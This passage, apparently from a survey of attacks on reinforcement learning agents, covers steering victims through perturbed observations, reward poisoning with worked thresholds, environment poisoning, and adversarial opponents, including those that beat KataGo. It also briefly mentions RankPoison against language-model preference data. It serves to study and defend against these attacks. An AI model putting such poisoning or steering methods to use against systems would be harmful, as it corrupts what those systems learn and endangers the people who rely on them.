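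P(σ₀ preferred) = exp R̂(σ₀) / [exp R̂(σ₀) + exp R̂(σ₁)],

where R̂ is the sum of r̂ over a recording. Training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities fit the answers.

RAT trains three further networks together:

- The intention policy learns to earn as much of the predicted reward as possible, so it shows what the desired behaviour looks like action by action.
- The adversary learns perturbations that bring the victim's action probabilities close to those of the intention policy.
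- The weighting function decides how much each state counts in the adversary's training, and favours states where a close match most improves the resulting behaviour.

The victims were simulated robot arms trained with SAC. In the "manipulation" tests, the attacker tried to make the arm move an object to within 5 cm of a point far from its proper goal. In the "opposite" tests, the attacker tried to make the arm do the reverse of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over 30 episodes. For comparison, Bai and colleagues adapted SA-RL and PA-AD to maximize either the learned reward or the true reward of the target task.

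| Test | PA-AD, true reward | SA-RL, true reward | SA-RL, preferences | RAT, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation: door lock | 4.5 | 76.5 | 39.5 | 87.0 |
| Manipulation: window | 0.0 | 99.0 | 23.5 | 72.5 |
| Manipulation: drawer | 0.0 | 57.5 | 4.0 | 76.0 |
| Manipulation: faucet | 0.0 | 66.5 | 4.5 | 91.0 |
| Opposite: door lock | 9.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 99.0 |
| Opposite: window | 38.5 | 63.0 | 20.0 | 99.0 |
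| Opposite: drawer | 88.5 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 92.0 |
| Opposite: faucet | 19.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 96.0 |

RAT had the highest success rate in seven of the eight tests, although its lead in the opposite drawer test was well within the variation between runs. SA-RL with the true reward did better in the window manipulation test.

The intention policy accounts for most of RAT's success. Without it, the success rate in four tests fell from 81–99% to 0–22%. Removing the weighting function lowered the success rate by at most 11 percentage points, and slightly raised it in one test.

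In these measured tests, a program that always answered correctly gave the preferences in place of a human attacker. It gave 9,000 answers for the manipulation tasks, according to *RAT* (2024), the longer version of the paper. A human would make mistakes and might not have the patience for so many comparisons. Bai and colleagues also made simulated walking robots run backwards, stand on one foot and "dance", but they show these results as pictures, without success rates.

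### Steering from demonstrations

The attacks of Tretschk, Hussenot, Bai and their colleagues all use the victim's gradients. Yamabe and colleagues avoid this with the Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA), which needs only recordings of the desired behaviour. A second network learns to distinguish these recordings from the attacked victim's behaviour, and the attacker's reward increases as the two become harder to distinguish. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train the attacker, as in SA-RL.

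One version of BIA observes the victim's inputs and actions, and a "no-box" version observes only the inputs. Fan and colleagues point out that the victim must still take part in the attacker's training.

Yamabe and colleagues tested BIA on simulated robot arms that had learned the opposite of the target task. They used 20 recorded episodes, but as few as four worked nearly as well. The table shows how much of the target task's reward the victim earned in four of the ten tasks, when changes to the standardized observations were limited to an l-infinity norm of 0.3. Targeted PGD is a white-box attack that tries to match the target policy's action separately at each step.

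| Target task | Agent trained for it | Random noise | Targeted PGD | SA-RL, true reward | BIA | BIA, no-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,505 | 3,962 | 4,036 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 506 | 566 | 557 |
| Open faucet | 4,544 | 1,372 | 2,541 | 1,448 | 3,031 | 2,718 |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 589 | 640 | 1,937 | 2,043 | 1,906 |

BIA roughly matched SA-RL in most tasks without knowing the reward. Targeted PGD did worse than BIA even with full access to the network, because it doesn't plan for states in which the victim can't be made to take the action the attacker wants. No attack made the victim open the window reliably. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between what the victim had learned and what the attacker wanted. A small perturbation budget can therefore put some target behaviours out of reach.

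### What the attacker supplies and what counts as success

| Attack | What specifies the target | Access to the victim's network | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enchanting attack | One target frame | Yes | Final frame close to the target |
| Tretschk and colleagues | A reward | Yes, during training | Attacker's reward collected |
| Hussenot and colleagues | A complete policy | Yes | Share of actions that match, and return |
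| RAT | Preferences between recordings | Yes | Object reaches the chosen place, or opposite task completed |
| BIA | Recorded demonstrations | No | Target task's reward collected |

A complete policy gives the attacker the most detailed control, but someone has to train it first. A target frame is easy to supply but doesn't specify how the victim should reach it, so the victim could get there in a way the attacker did not want.

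The success rates are not comparable across rows. *SEBA* (2025), a black-box attack on agents that act from images, uses a still narrower test, counting a success whenever one component of the victim's action falls within a chosen range. An attacker could pass that test at many steps without leading the victim to a particular state.

### Why lost return is a poor measure

The return a victim loses is a poor measure of whether this kind of attack succeeded. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through either of two corridors and earns 10 both ways. An attacker who always sends it through the left corridor controls its route completely, but the return lost is 0. If the attacker mistakenly sends the robot down the stairs instead, the attack has failed, but the return falls by 20. In Hussenot and colleagues' experiments, the attacker made the victim play better, so the return lost was negative.

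An attack can also cause serious harm while raising the agent's return. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked agents trained with safe reinforcement learning by maximizing the agents' reward, which can push them past their safety limits. Zhu and colleagues later used this attack as a baseline, and their MinMax-R attack applies the same idea to teams of agents.

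The table shows the results for simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants", which earned reward for running fast or for circling:

| Task | Return, no attack | Return under attack | Safety cost, no attack | Safety cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 560.9 | 625.1 | 0.2 | 184.1 |
| Drone, run | 346.1 | 359.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 |
| Ant, run | 703.1 | 714.4 | 1.3 | 120.7 |
| Car, circle | 446.8 | 296.2 | 1.3 | 89.2 |
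| Drone, circle | 706.9 | 121.9 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| Ant, circle | 186.7 | 232.4 | 4.5 | 80.6 |

The return rose in four of the six tasks, while the safety cost rose in all six. In the other two, the return fell sharply although the attacker was trying to raise it, so an operator watching the return would have noticed. Liu and colleagues computed each perturbation from the victim's estimates of future reward, which assume that no further attacks follow.

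A better measure for a steering attack is how far it moves the victim from its usual behaviour towards the target. On a scale where random noise is 0% and an agent trained for the target task is 100%, BIA scored about 84% when the target was to close the window and about 6% when it was to open it.

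## Corrupting the reward while the agent learns

False rewards matter only while the agent is learning, because a trained policy no longer uses rewards. An attacker who corrupts rewards has to act earlier than one who alters observations, but can also stop earlier. If training produces a bad policy, the agent will follow it after deployment, even when its observations are correct and nobody interferes.

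If the agent keeps learning after the attack, uncorrupted rewards can repair its policy, but only for actions it still tries. An agent that has learned to avoid a good action rarely collects the rewards that would correct its estimate of that action's value.

### How a false reward reverses a preference

On the landing, the robot earns 10 for going straight and −10 for veering. Suppose that it learns by Q-learning, which moves the Q-value of the chosen action part of the way towards the reward received:

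Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + α(r + δ)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the attacker's change to the reward. In a longer task, the last bracket also includes γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the robot has already learned the correct Q-values. One false reward changes Q(straight) from 10 to 10 + 0.1δ. To push it below −10, the attacker must subtract more than 200 from the reward. This threshold is the gap between the two Q-values, 20, divided by α.

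Smaller changes work if the attacker repeats them. If the attacker subtracts 30 from every reward for going straight, then after n such rewards

Q(straight) = 10 − 30(1 − 0.9ⁿ),

which is below −10 from the eleventh false reward onwards. Subtracting 20 or less is never enough, however often the attacker does it. An attacker who also raises the reward for veering needs to change each reward by only a little over 10, half the gap.

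The attacker can also corrupt fewer rewards by making each change larger. Subtracting c from a random share p of the rewards for going straight lowers their average by pc, and pc must exceed 20 to reverse the preference in the long run. With c = 40, the attacker must corrupt more than half of these rewards, and with c = 100, more than a fifth.

After eleven false rewards of the first kind, the robot prefers to veer. If it never explores, it will veer forever, even if the attacker leaves. If it picks a random action in 10% of episodes, it goes straight about once in 20 episodes, and the first correct reward raises Q(straight) from −10.6 to −8.5, so the robot prefers to go straight again. If the attacker stays and corrupts these trials, they can push Q(straight) close to −20. The robot then needs four trials with correct rewards to recover, which takes about 80 episodes.

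### Flipping the reward at the goal

Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, varied how often the victim received false rewards and how it explored. The victim used Sarsa, with a learning rate of 0.125, to learn to cross 50 random grids of 20 by 20 cells. Reaching a goal earned a reward of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and every other move earned nothing. The attacker knew nothing about the victim. Each time the victim reached a goal, the attacker flipped the sign of the reward with probability p.

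In the first set of tests, the victim learned undisturbed for 1,000 episodes before the attacks began. At p = 0.3, a victim that always took its preferred action lost its policy completely. Victims that took a random action in a small share of steps partly recovered, but those that explored through a softmax did not recover. At p above 0.4, every learned policy failed.

After flipping, a reward of r averages r(1 − 2p), so the rewards still favour the goal on average until p reaches 0.5. Chance probably explains the failures at lower p. If the last move before a goal worth 1 always succeeds, its Q-value at p = 0.4 averages 0.2 but typically varies by about 0.25 around that, so it often falls below 0. Any action with a Q-value of 0 then looks better, and a victim that stays away from the goals receives no correct rewards.

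Other victims began by exploring all the time and reduced their exploration steadily to zero over 5,000 episodes. Even when the attacks started in the first episode, these victims did almost as well as usual with p below 0.3. At 0.3 and 0.4, their policies got worse as exploration fell, and at 0.5 and above they failed throughout.

Majadas and colleagues counted the false rewards an attacker needed to destroy a policy, and found that flipping every goal reward (p = 1) required the fewest. With p = 0.7, fewer than 400 false rewards destroyed each policy in the comparison, and with p = 1 about half as many were enough. At p = 0.3 the attacker needed more than 1,000, but this figure comes from the victims that explored most, which the comparison at p = 0.7 did not include.

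The result makes sense because correct rewards received between attacks undo some of the damage. Once the victim stops reaching any goal, the attacker also has no more rewards to corrupt, so succeeding quickly keeps the total number of corrupted rewards low.

### How small a false reward can be

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much an attacker must be able to change each reward to impose a chosen policy on a Q-learning agent. Let Δ be the largest change allowed at one step. Adding Δ to every reward raises each Q-value by Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run, and subtracting Δ lowers each by the same amount, which is the furthest any attack can move a Q-value.

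To reverse a gap of g between two actions, the attacker can at most raise one Q-value and lower the other by this amount. This gives a lower threshold:

Δ₂ = (1 − γ)g/2,

where g is the largest gap that the target policy requires the attacker to reverse in any state. Below Δ₂, the attacker can't make the victim keep to the target policy. Below another threshold, Δ₁, the victim eventually learns the correct policy despite the attack. Δ₁ has the same form but uses the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state.

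There is also an upper threshold, above which an attack always succeeds:

Δ₃ = (1 + γ)g/2

The proof is constructive. The attacker makes a false table of Q-values by raising the true value of each target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lowering that of each competing action by the same amount. The attacker then computes the rewards that would make this table correct and gives them to the victim. Each differs from the true reward by at most Δ, and the victim learns the false table.

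On the landing, no reward follows the move, so γ has no effect and both thresholds equal 10, half the gap. In longer tasks the thresholds differ. With γ = 0.9, the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one, and the theory does not show whether an attack can succeed between them.

The paper's main example is a row of five cells with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal gives 1, so the victim should always move right. The attacker wants the victim to move left in the leftmost cell, where it would bump into the wall. For this target, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.0069 and Δ₃ is 0.132.

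Attacks succeeded with Δ = 0.1, so exceeding the upper threshold is sufficient but not necessary. The experiments did not test the guarantee of safety, because every Δ was well above 0.0069. They also kept the learning rate at 0.9, while the proofs assume it shrinks over time.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions. Multiplying every reward by ten raises all the thresholds tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same.

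### Attackers that follow the victim's learning

The attack built from a false table is non-adaptive, so the false reward depends on what just happened in the environment but not on what the victim has learned so far. This attack can be very slow. In the row of cells, the victim starts next to the goal and must reach the leftmost cell before the attacker can teach it anything there. It moves left only when it explores, about 5% of the time, so getting there takes about 8,000 steps on average. Each extra cell multiplies this time by roughly 19.

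An adaptive attacker also reads the victim's current Q-values, and can use false rewards to lead the victim to the right place. The Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang, Ma and colleagues works as follows:

1. The attacker lists the states in which it wants to control the victim's action, starting with the one furthest from the start.
2. It finds the first state on the list where the victim does not yet prefer the target action.
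3. It works out a temporary policy that leads the victim there without undoing what it has already taught.
4. If the victim's latest action fits this policy, the attacker raises the reward just enough to make that action the victim's favourite. Otherwise, it lowers the reward just enough to put the action below the desired one.

Working through the furthest states first matters because the victim does not have to pass through them to reach the nearer ones.

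The table shows the average number of steps, out of 100,000, on which the victim's Q-values did not yet match the target policy. In the last row, a second learning agent adjusted the false rewards further.

| Attack | Largest change per reward, Δ | Steps without the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack | 1 | 30.4 |
| Fast Adaptive Attack, adjusted by learning | 1 | 13 |

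A larger Δ helped the non-adaptive attacks only slightly, so the larger changes allowed to the adaptive attackers do not explain the difference. But adaptive attacks do need larger changes to be fast, since at Δ = 0.1 they were no better than non-adaptive ones. A change of 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal, so someone checking individual rewards might well notice it.

In theory, the Fast Adaptive Attack takes a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, while non-adaptive attacks can take exponentially many. The polynomial result holds only if the attacker wants to control very few states, because each additional target state multiplies part of the bound, by 20 when there are two actions and 10% exploration. In experiments on rows of 3 to 12 cells, attack time grew roughly in proportion to the row's length for adaptive attacks and exponentially for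 non-adaptive ones.

The same approach works on a neural network if the attacker also reads the network's parameters. In a test on cart-pole, a trained attacker ruined a DQN agent much faster than one that subtracted 1.1 from every reward. The researchers froze all but the last layer of the victim's network to keep the attacker's input small.

### Choosing which rewards to corrupt

Few attackers could read a victim's Q-values during training. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the learning method nor how the environment works, and sees only the current state, action and reward. They compared three attacks:

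- The random-time attack changes rewards by a fixed amount at random steps.
- The action evasion attack picks a random action for each state in advance and lowers the reward whenever the victim takes it.
- The action inducing attack also picks a random action for each state, but lowers the reward whenever the victim takes any other action.

When actions are continuous, the last two attacks treat similar actions as the same. Each attack could corrupt between 0.5% and 20% of training steps, depending on the test. The victim agents learned eight control tasks with six methods, including DDPG, SAC and PPO.

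In most cases, the random-time attack left the victim with a policy about as good as usual. The landing example shows why, since subtracting 30 from a random half of all rewards lowers the average by 15 for both actions and leaves the gap between them at 20. Such an attack can change the ranking of policies if their episodes differ in length, but often it does not.

The other two attacks usually did serious damage, but neither worked in every test. Both failed against one variant of DQN on LunarLander, for example. They stay within a small budget because the victim learns to avoid the actions that lead to a lower reward. In mountain car, the victim rarely took those actions after the first few rounds of training, so the attacker had few rewards left to corrupt. However, Xu and colleagues made each change larger than the whole range of average reward per step, because smaller changes might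 not affect learning.

Kos and Song found that timed observation attacks have a similar advantage over blind ones. The strategically timed attack uses the victim's preferences to decide when to attack, much as the Fast Adaptive Attack uses the victim's Q-values.

An observation attacker looks for a state in which one wrong action loses a lot of return. A reward attacker instead tries to change the victim's estimate of a particular action, and usually has to corrupt many rewards for that action before correct ones can undo the effect. This is why flipping every goal reward was the most efficient attack for Majadas and colleagues, while perturbing every observation is often wasteful.

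### Tasks that resist cheap corruption

Some tasks are hard to poison even when the learner isn't designed to resist attacks. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied agents in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. They call a task attackable if an attacker can make the agent follow the target policy in almost all episodes while the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

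Suppose a victim chooses between steering angles of −1, 0 and 1, and estimates the reward as a straight-line function of the angle. False rewards can tilt the line so that −1 or 1 looks best. A straight line can't be highest only in the middle, so a small amount of tampering can't make the victim prefer an angle of 0.

The general test is an optimization problem over false rewards that fit the linear model and leave the reward for the target actions unchanged. It maximizes the margin by which the target actions are better than all others, and the task is attackable only if this maximum is above 0. For tasks with a separate Q-value for each state and action, a version of the test gives the same threshold Δ₃ as the earlier theory.

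Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked these predictions on linear approximations of HalfCheetah, mountain car and a pendulum, with 100 environments for each prediction. The attacker achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the environments that the test classified as vulnerable, and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classified as robust. The original task may still be vulnerable even if its approximation is robust, and training a new approximation of the same task could change the classification.

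The attack also has a black-box version, in which the attacker estimates what it needs from the victim's experience. The total corruption over T episodes grows at most roughly as T^(3/4), so the bound increases about 1,000-fold when the number of episodes increases 10,000-fold. This bound assumes that the attacker knows the features and that the victim uses a particular family of learning methods.

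### Learned rewards that train an opponent

An attacker can also design rewards for its own agent instead of corrupting the victim's. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) call these "adversarial rewards", but their method, ARCS, is not reward poisoning because the victim has already finished training. The attacker controls another agent in the same environment, such as an opponent in a wrestling match. It sees both agents' observations but cannot access the victim's network or alter the victim's observations, actions or rewards.

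OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o writes four candidate reward functions for the attacking agent. The agent trains briefly on each, and GPT-4o picks the best based on the results and uses it to write four more. Four rounds of this process were enough. In a second stage, the attacker looks for states in which a random action by the victim would do the most harm, and trains its agent to exploit them. This stage also uses the victim's recorded actions.

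The table shows the attack's success rate in three simulated contests and three driving tasks. The fixed reward comes from earlier work and combines the attacker's success with the victim's failure.

| Task | Win-or-lose reward | Fixed reward | Written reward | Written reward and second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo wrestling | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Blocking a runner | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
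| Penalty kicks | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Motorway merge | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Motorway exit | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Motorway cut-in | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The written rewards improved on the fixed reward by 0.06 to 0.18, and the second stage added another 0.03 to 0.07. The second stage uses the same idea as timed observation attacks. In the wrestling task, forcing random actions in the selected states raised the victim's failure rate from 0.65 to 0.88, while forcing the same number in randomly chosen states raised it only to 0.68.

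### Access to the reward channel

An attacker could poison rewards by tampering with a sensor, a feedback link or a simulator during training. In other systems the reward comes from users, for example as clicks on a recommendation. An attacker can then give false feedback without breaking into anything, but controls only its own share of the feedback. The survey by Wu and colleagues includes RankPoison, an attack on the human preference data that developers use to train reward models for language models.

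An attacker can corrupt the reward without detailed knowledge of the victim, though such knowledge helps. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents U2, an attack on a series of agents in which the attacker initially knows neither the environment nor how the agents learn. The paper proves that U2 can nearly match the best white-box attack. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) describe an attacker that learns from the same samples as the victim while altering both the rewards and the recorded next states.

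### Clipping and checking rewards

A simple defence is to clip rewards, which means replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. In the landing example, clipping to the range from −10 to 10 would rule out the single huge false reward. It would not stop an attacker from repeatedly swapping the rewards for going straight and veering, because both values are within the range.

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, defended a SAC agent that learned to direct radio signals in a simulated wireless network. The attacker flipped the sign of the reward, or scaled it down, whenever the agent was doing well. The defence clipped each reward to between −2 and 2, then discarded it if it was more than a set number of standard deviations from the average of recently accepted rewards.

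Sign flips left the undefended agent with a poor policy. The network's average data rate was higher and more stable with the defence, and a limit of one standard deviation worked better than a looser one. The check must account for most of the improvement, since flipping the sign of a reward between −2 and 2 gives another reward in the same range.

Tashman and Cherkaoui tested the defence only against sign flips, although scaling rewards down did more harm than flipping them in one of their settings. A scaled-down reward can be closer to the average and so harder to detect. The defence also assumes that the first ten rewards are genuine. An attacker might also shift later rewards gradually enough that the average moves with them.

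The check would fail in the grids of Majadas and colleagues, where almost every reward is 0. After ten rewards of 0, the average and standard deviation are both 0, so the check would discard every genuine reward for reaching a goal.

A defender can also give the agent information about its task that does not come through the reward channel. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied rewards that are wrong because of sensor errors or software bugs. They found that richer data, such as demonstrations of good behaviour, can sometimes completely overcome systematic sensor errors. Adding randomness to the agent's choices, so that it pursues high observed rewards less single-mindedly, helped only partly and under further assumptions.

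## Changing the environment's dynamics or the opponent in it

An attacker who controls how the environment responds can make a good action actually bad, whereas a reward attacker only makes it look bad. The victim's observations remain accurate. The attacker might change which states the victim's actions lead to, push the victim, or act as another agent in the same environment.

### Making a chosen policy the best one

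*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who wants the victim to learn a particular target policy, π†. The attacker changes the transition probabilities so that π† is the best policy in the altered environment, then lets the victim learn it. The attacker needs to know the original transitions and rewards, but not how the victim learns.

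The victim maximizes ρ, its average reward per step in a task that never ends. With T for the original transition probabilities and T̂ for the altered ones, the attacker's problem is to

minimize ‖T̂ − T‖ subject to ρ(π†, T̂) ≥ ρ(π, T̂) + m for every other policy π,

where m is the margin by which the target policy must win. To measure the cost, the attacker takes each state and action in turn and adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the next states. A norm such as l-infinity or l1 then combines these sums.

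Suppose a warehouse robot earns 1 on every step while it is moving and 0 while it is stuck. It can use the left aisle, where it gets stuck with probability 0.05 per step, or the right aisle, where the probability is 0.2. Once stuck, it frees itself with probability 0.2 per step. If q is the probability of getting stuck, the robot moves for a share 0.2/(0.2 + q) of the time, and this share is also its average reward. The attacker wants it to prefer the right aisle by a margin of 0.1:

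| What the attacker changes | Chance of getting stuck, left | Chance of getting stuck, right | Average reward, left | Average reward, right | Cost (l-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Left aisle only | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both aisles | 0.152 | 0.098 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the chance of getting stuck rises by 0.25 and the chance of moving on falls by 0.25, which gives a cost of 0.5.

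If the robot is still learning and every altered step counts, changing only the left aisle requires less change in total than changing both, even though it looks like the larger attack. Once the robot has settled on the right aisle, an attacker who changes both must keep improving that aisle indefinitely, while one who changes only the left aisle alters nothing unless the robot tries it again. For learning victims, Rakhsha and colleagues therefore leave the target policy's actions untouched. They prove that the average amount of change per step then falls towards zero, provided that the victim's regret (the reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start) grows more slowly than the number of steps. For a given regret, a larger margin makes the victim deviate less often but requires larger changes.

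The restriction also makes the problem easier to solve. The general version is non-convex, so a solver can get stuck on a poor solution, while the restricted version splits into a small convex problem for each state and competing action. In a test environment with 100 states, solving the general problem approximately took 157 seconds, while solving the restricted one exactly took 1.2 seconds.

Rakhsha and colleagues show that, in both versions, the attacker only has to compare the target policy with the policies that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions, there are 100 such policies, out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ in total.

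An attacker can impose any target policy by changing the rewards enough, but changing the transitions does not always work. If the warehouse robot also earned 1 while stuck, where its actions led would make no difference to its reward. In a chain of four states, the researchers found no feasible attack on the transitions once the margin exceeded 0.85.

They suggest inventory management as a realistic target, because supply and demand determine what happens after each decision. An extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha and Radanovic, 2020), covers an attacker who manipulates both rewards and transitions.

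### A second agent that pushes the victim

In a physical task, an attacker can change what happens by applying a force, without needing a table of transition probabilities. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second agent to apply such forces. They wanted to make the victim more robust, and reasoned that many differences between a simulator and the real world act like extra forces. For example, unexpectedly high friction resembles a push against the direction of motion.

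The two agents train in turns:

1. The victim trains for several rounds against a fixed adversary, and learns to earn reward despite the pushes.
2. The adversary trains for several rounds against the now fixed victim. Its reward is the victim's with the sign reversed.
3. The two steps repeat for a set number of iterations.

The adversary could push only at chosen points, such as the foot of the one-legged Hopper or both feet of Walker2d. On the inverted pendulum, it learned to push a tilted pole further over when the cart was still. When the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling.

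Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with the adversary and 50 without. The table gives the mean return of the best policy of each kind when nobody pushes:

| Task | Ordinary training | Training with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |

The best policies improved on two tasks and got very slightly worse on two. The average over all 50 runs improved on all four harder tasks, so the method seems to help mainly by making bad training runs rarer. The policies trained with the adversary also performed better when masses and friction changed, and against a new adversary that the researchers trained to attack each finished policy.

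The strength of the push corresponds to the perturbation budget in an observation attack. If the push is too strong, the victim can never complete the task and has nothing to learn from. The adversary can also learn faster than the victim, which produces overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training (*Taming the Adversary*, 2026). Some later methods add stability conditions from control theory, which need extra tuning. Others let the adversary alter only the victim's actions, which is less suited to lasting changes in the dynamics.

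### Attacks that leave the task solvable

A single limit on attack strength is hard to set because some places are more dangerous than others. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge, where a disturbance that an agent could recover from on open ground may make crossing impossible for any policy. The agent should learn to avoid the bridge if there is another route; otherwise, the attack has to be weaker there.

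The proposed rule limits the attack by what it leaves achievable. For every state and action, the best policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst).

Here Q_clean is the best possible return without an attack, Q_worst is the best possible return against the strongest attack, and α is a number between 0 and 1. For the robot on the landing, Q_clean is 10, and Q_worst is −10 if the strongest attacker can always send it down the stairs. With α = 0.6, the robot must still be able to get an expected return of at least −10 + 0.6 × 20 = 2, so the attacker may make it fall up to 40% of the time.

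The value of α also determines how cautious an agent trained against such attacks becomes. The agent switches to a safer route roughly when the improvement in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the return it gives up in normal conditions. This ratio is 0.43 at α = 0.3 and 1.5 at α = 0.6. In a grid world with attacks on the dynamics, an agent that planned for the unrestricted worst case was so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while an agent that used α = 0.3 reached the goal.

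The rule protects only the best adapted policy, so a permitted attack can still do a lot of harm to the victim's current one. With neural networks, nobody knows the best adapted policy, so the method substitutes a copy of the victim that lags slightly behind it. A critic estimates the return at 40 attack strengths, and the attacker uses the estimates to choose a strength for each step.

The neural-network experiments so far cover only observation attacks on HalfCheetah. An agent trained with α = 0.6 earned more reward than agents trained at a fixed or randomly chosen attack strength, both without an attack and at every strength tested. It is not yet known whether this advantage extends to pushes and changed friction.

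### An opponent that wins by lying down

In a task with two agents, each is part of the other's environment. An attacker who controls one of them can change what the other observes simply by moving. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) on simulated robots that competed in pairs. Earlier researchers had trained the victims for at least 680 million steps by self-play, in which an agent practises against old versions of its opponent.

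The victim's policy was fixed, so the adversary faced an ordinary Markov decision process, as a trained observation attacker does. It learned with PPO, receiving a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw. It needed to play against the victim but had no access to the victim's network. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and used 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victim.

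In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line past a blocker. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, while an adversarial blocker stopped it in 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from the victim by replacing its observed position with a fixed, typical starting position:

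| Victim | Loses to ordinary blocker | Loses to adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Cannot see its opponent | 78% | About 1% |

When blinded, the victim did much worse against the ordinary blocker but became nearly unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have won through the victim's observations of it, since physical interference would also have worked on a blinded victim.

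Unusual behavior alone was not enough to make an opponent effective. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in this contest and in sumo wrestling, though they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts. The adversary's postures worked because training had selected them for their effect on this victim.

The attack was weaker when the adversary had to stay standing. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, falling over loses the match, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than an ordinary opponent did.

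The adversary won far less often with four-legged "ant" robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of joint readings through which it can influence the victim, 15 instead of 24. But the ants may simply be harder to topple because they have four legs.

Training the victim further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in the blocking contest from 87% to about 10%. A victim trained further against only the adversary lost its ability to play ordinary opponents. One trained against both lost to the ordinary blocker in 57% of games, up from 48%. New adversaries trained against these victims won at least as often as the first, but they had to use a different method, tripping the runner up.

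### Beating superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially skilled, so they might have been vulnerable because they played poorly in general. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

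The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The adversary searched ahead, using that network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random parameters and trained against weak early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. In Go, a game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. A simple rule against passing too early defeated the attack completely.

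Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The table shows how often it beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
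| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but that is too slow to be a practical defence. The last two win rates are uncertain by 11 or 12 percentage points because they come from only 50 games each.

The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

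Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of games against the program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The attack transferred better to human play. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including while giving it a nine-stone head start. Once someone has found the weakness, a skilled player can exploit it without access to the network.

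### Attempts to repair the Go programs

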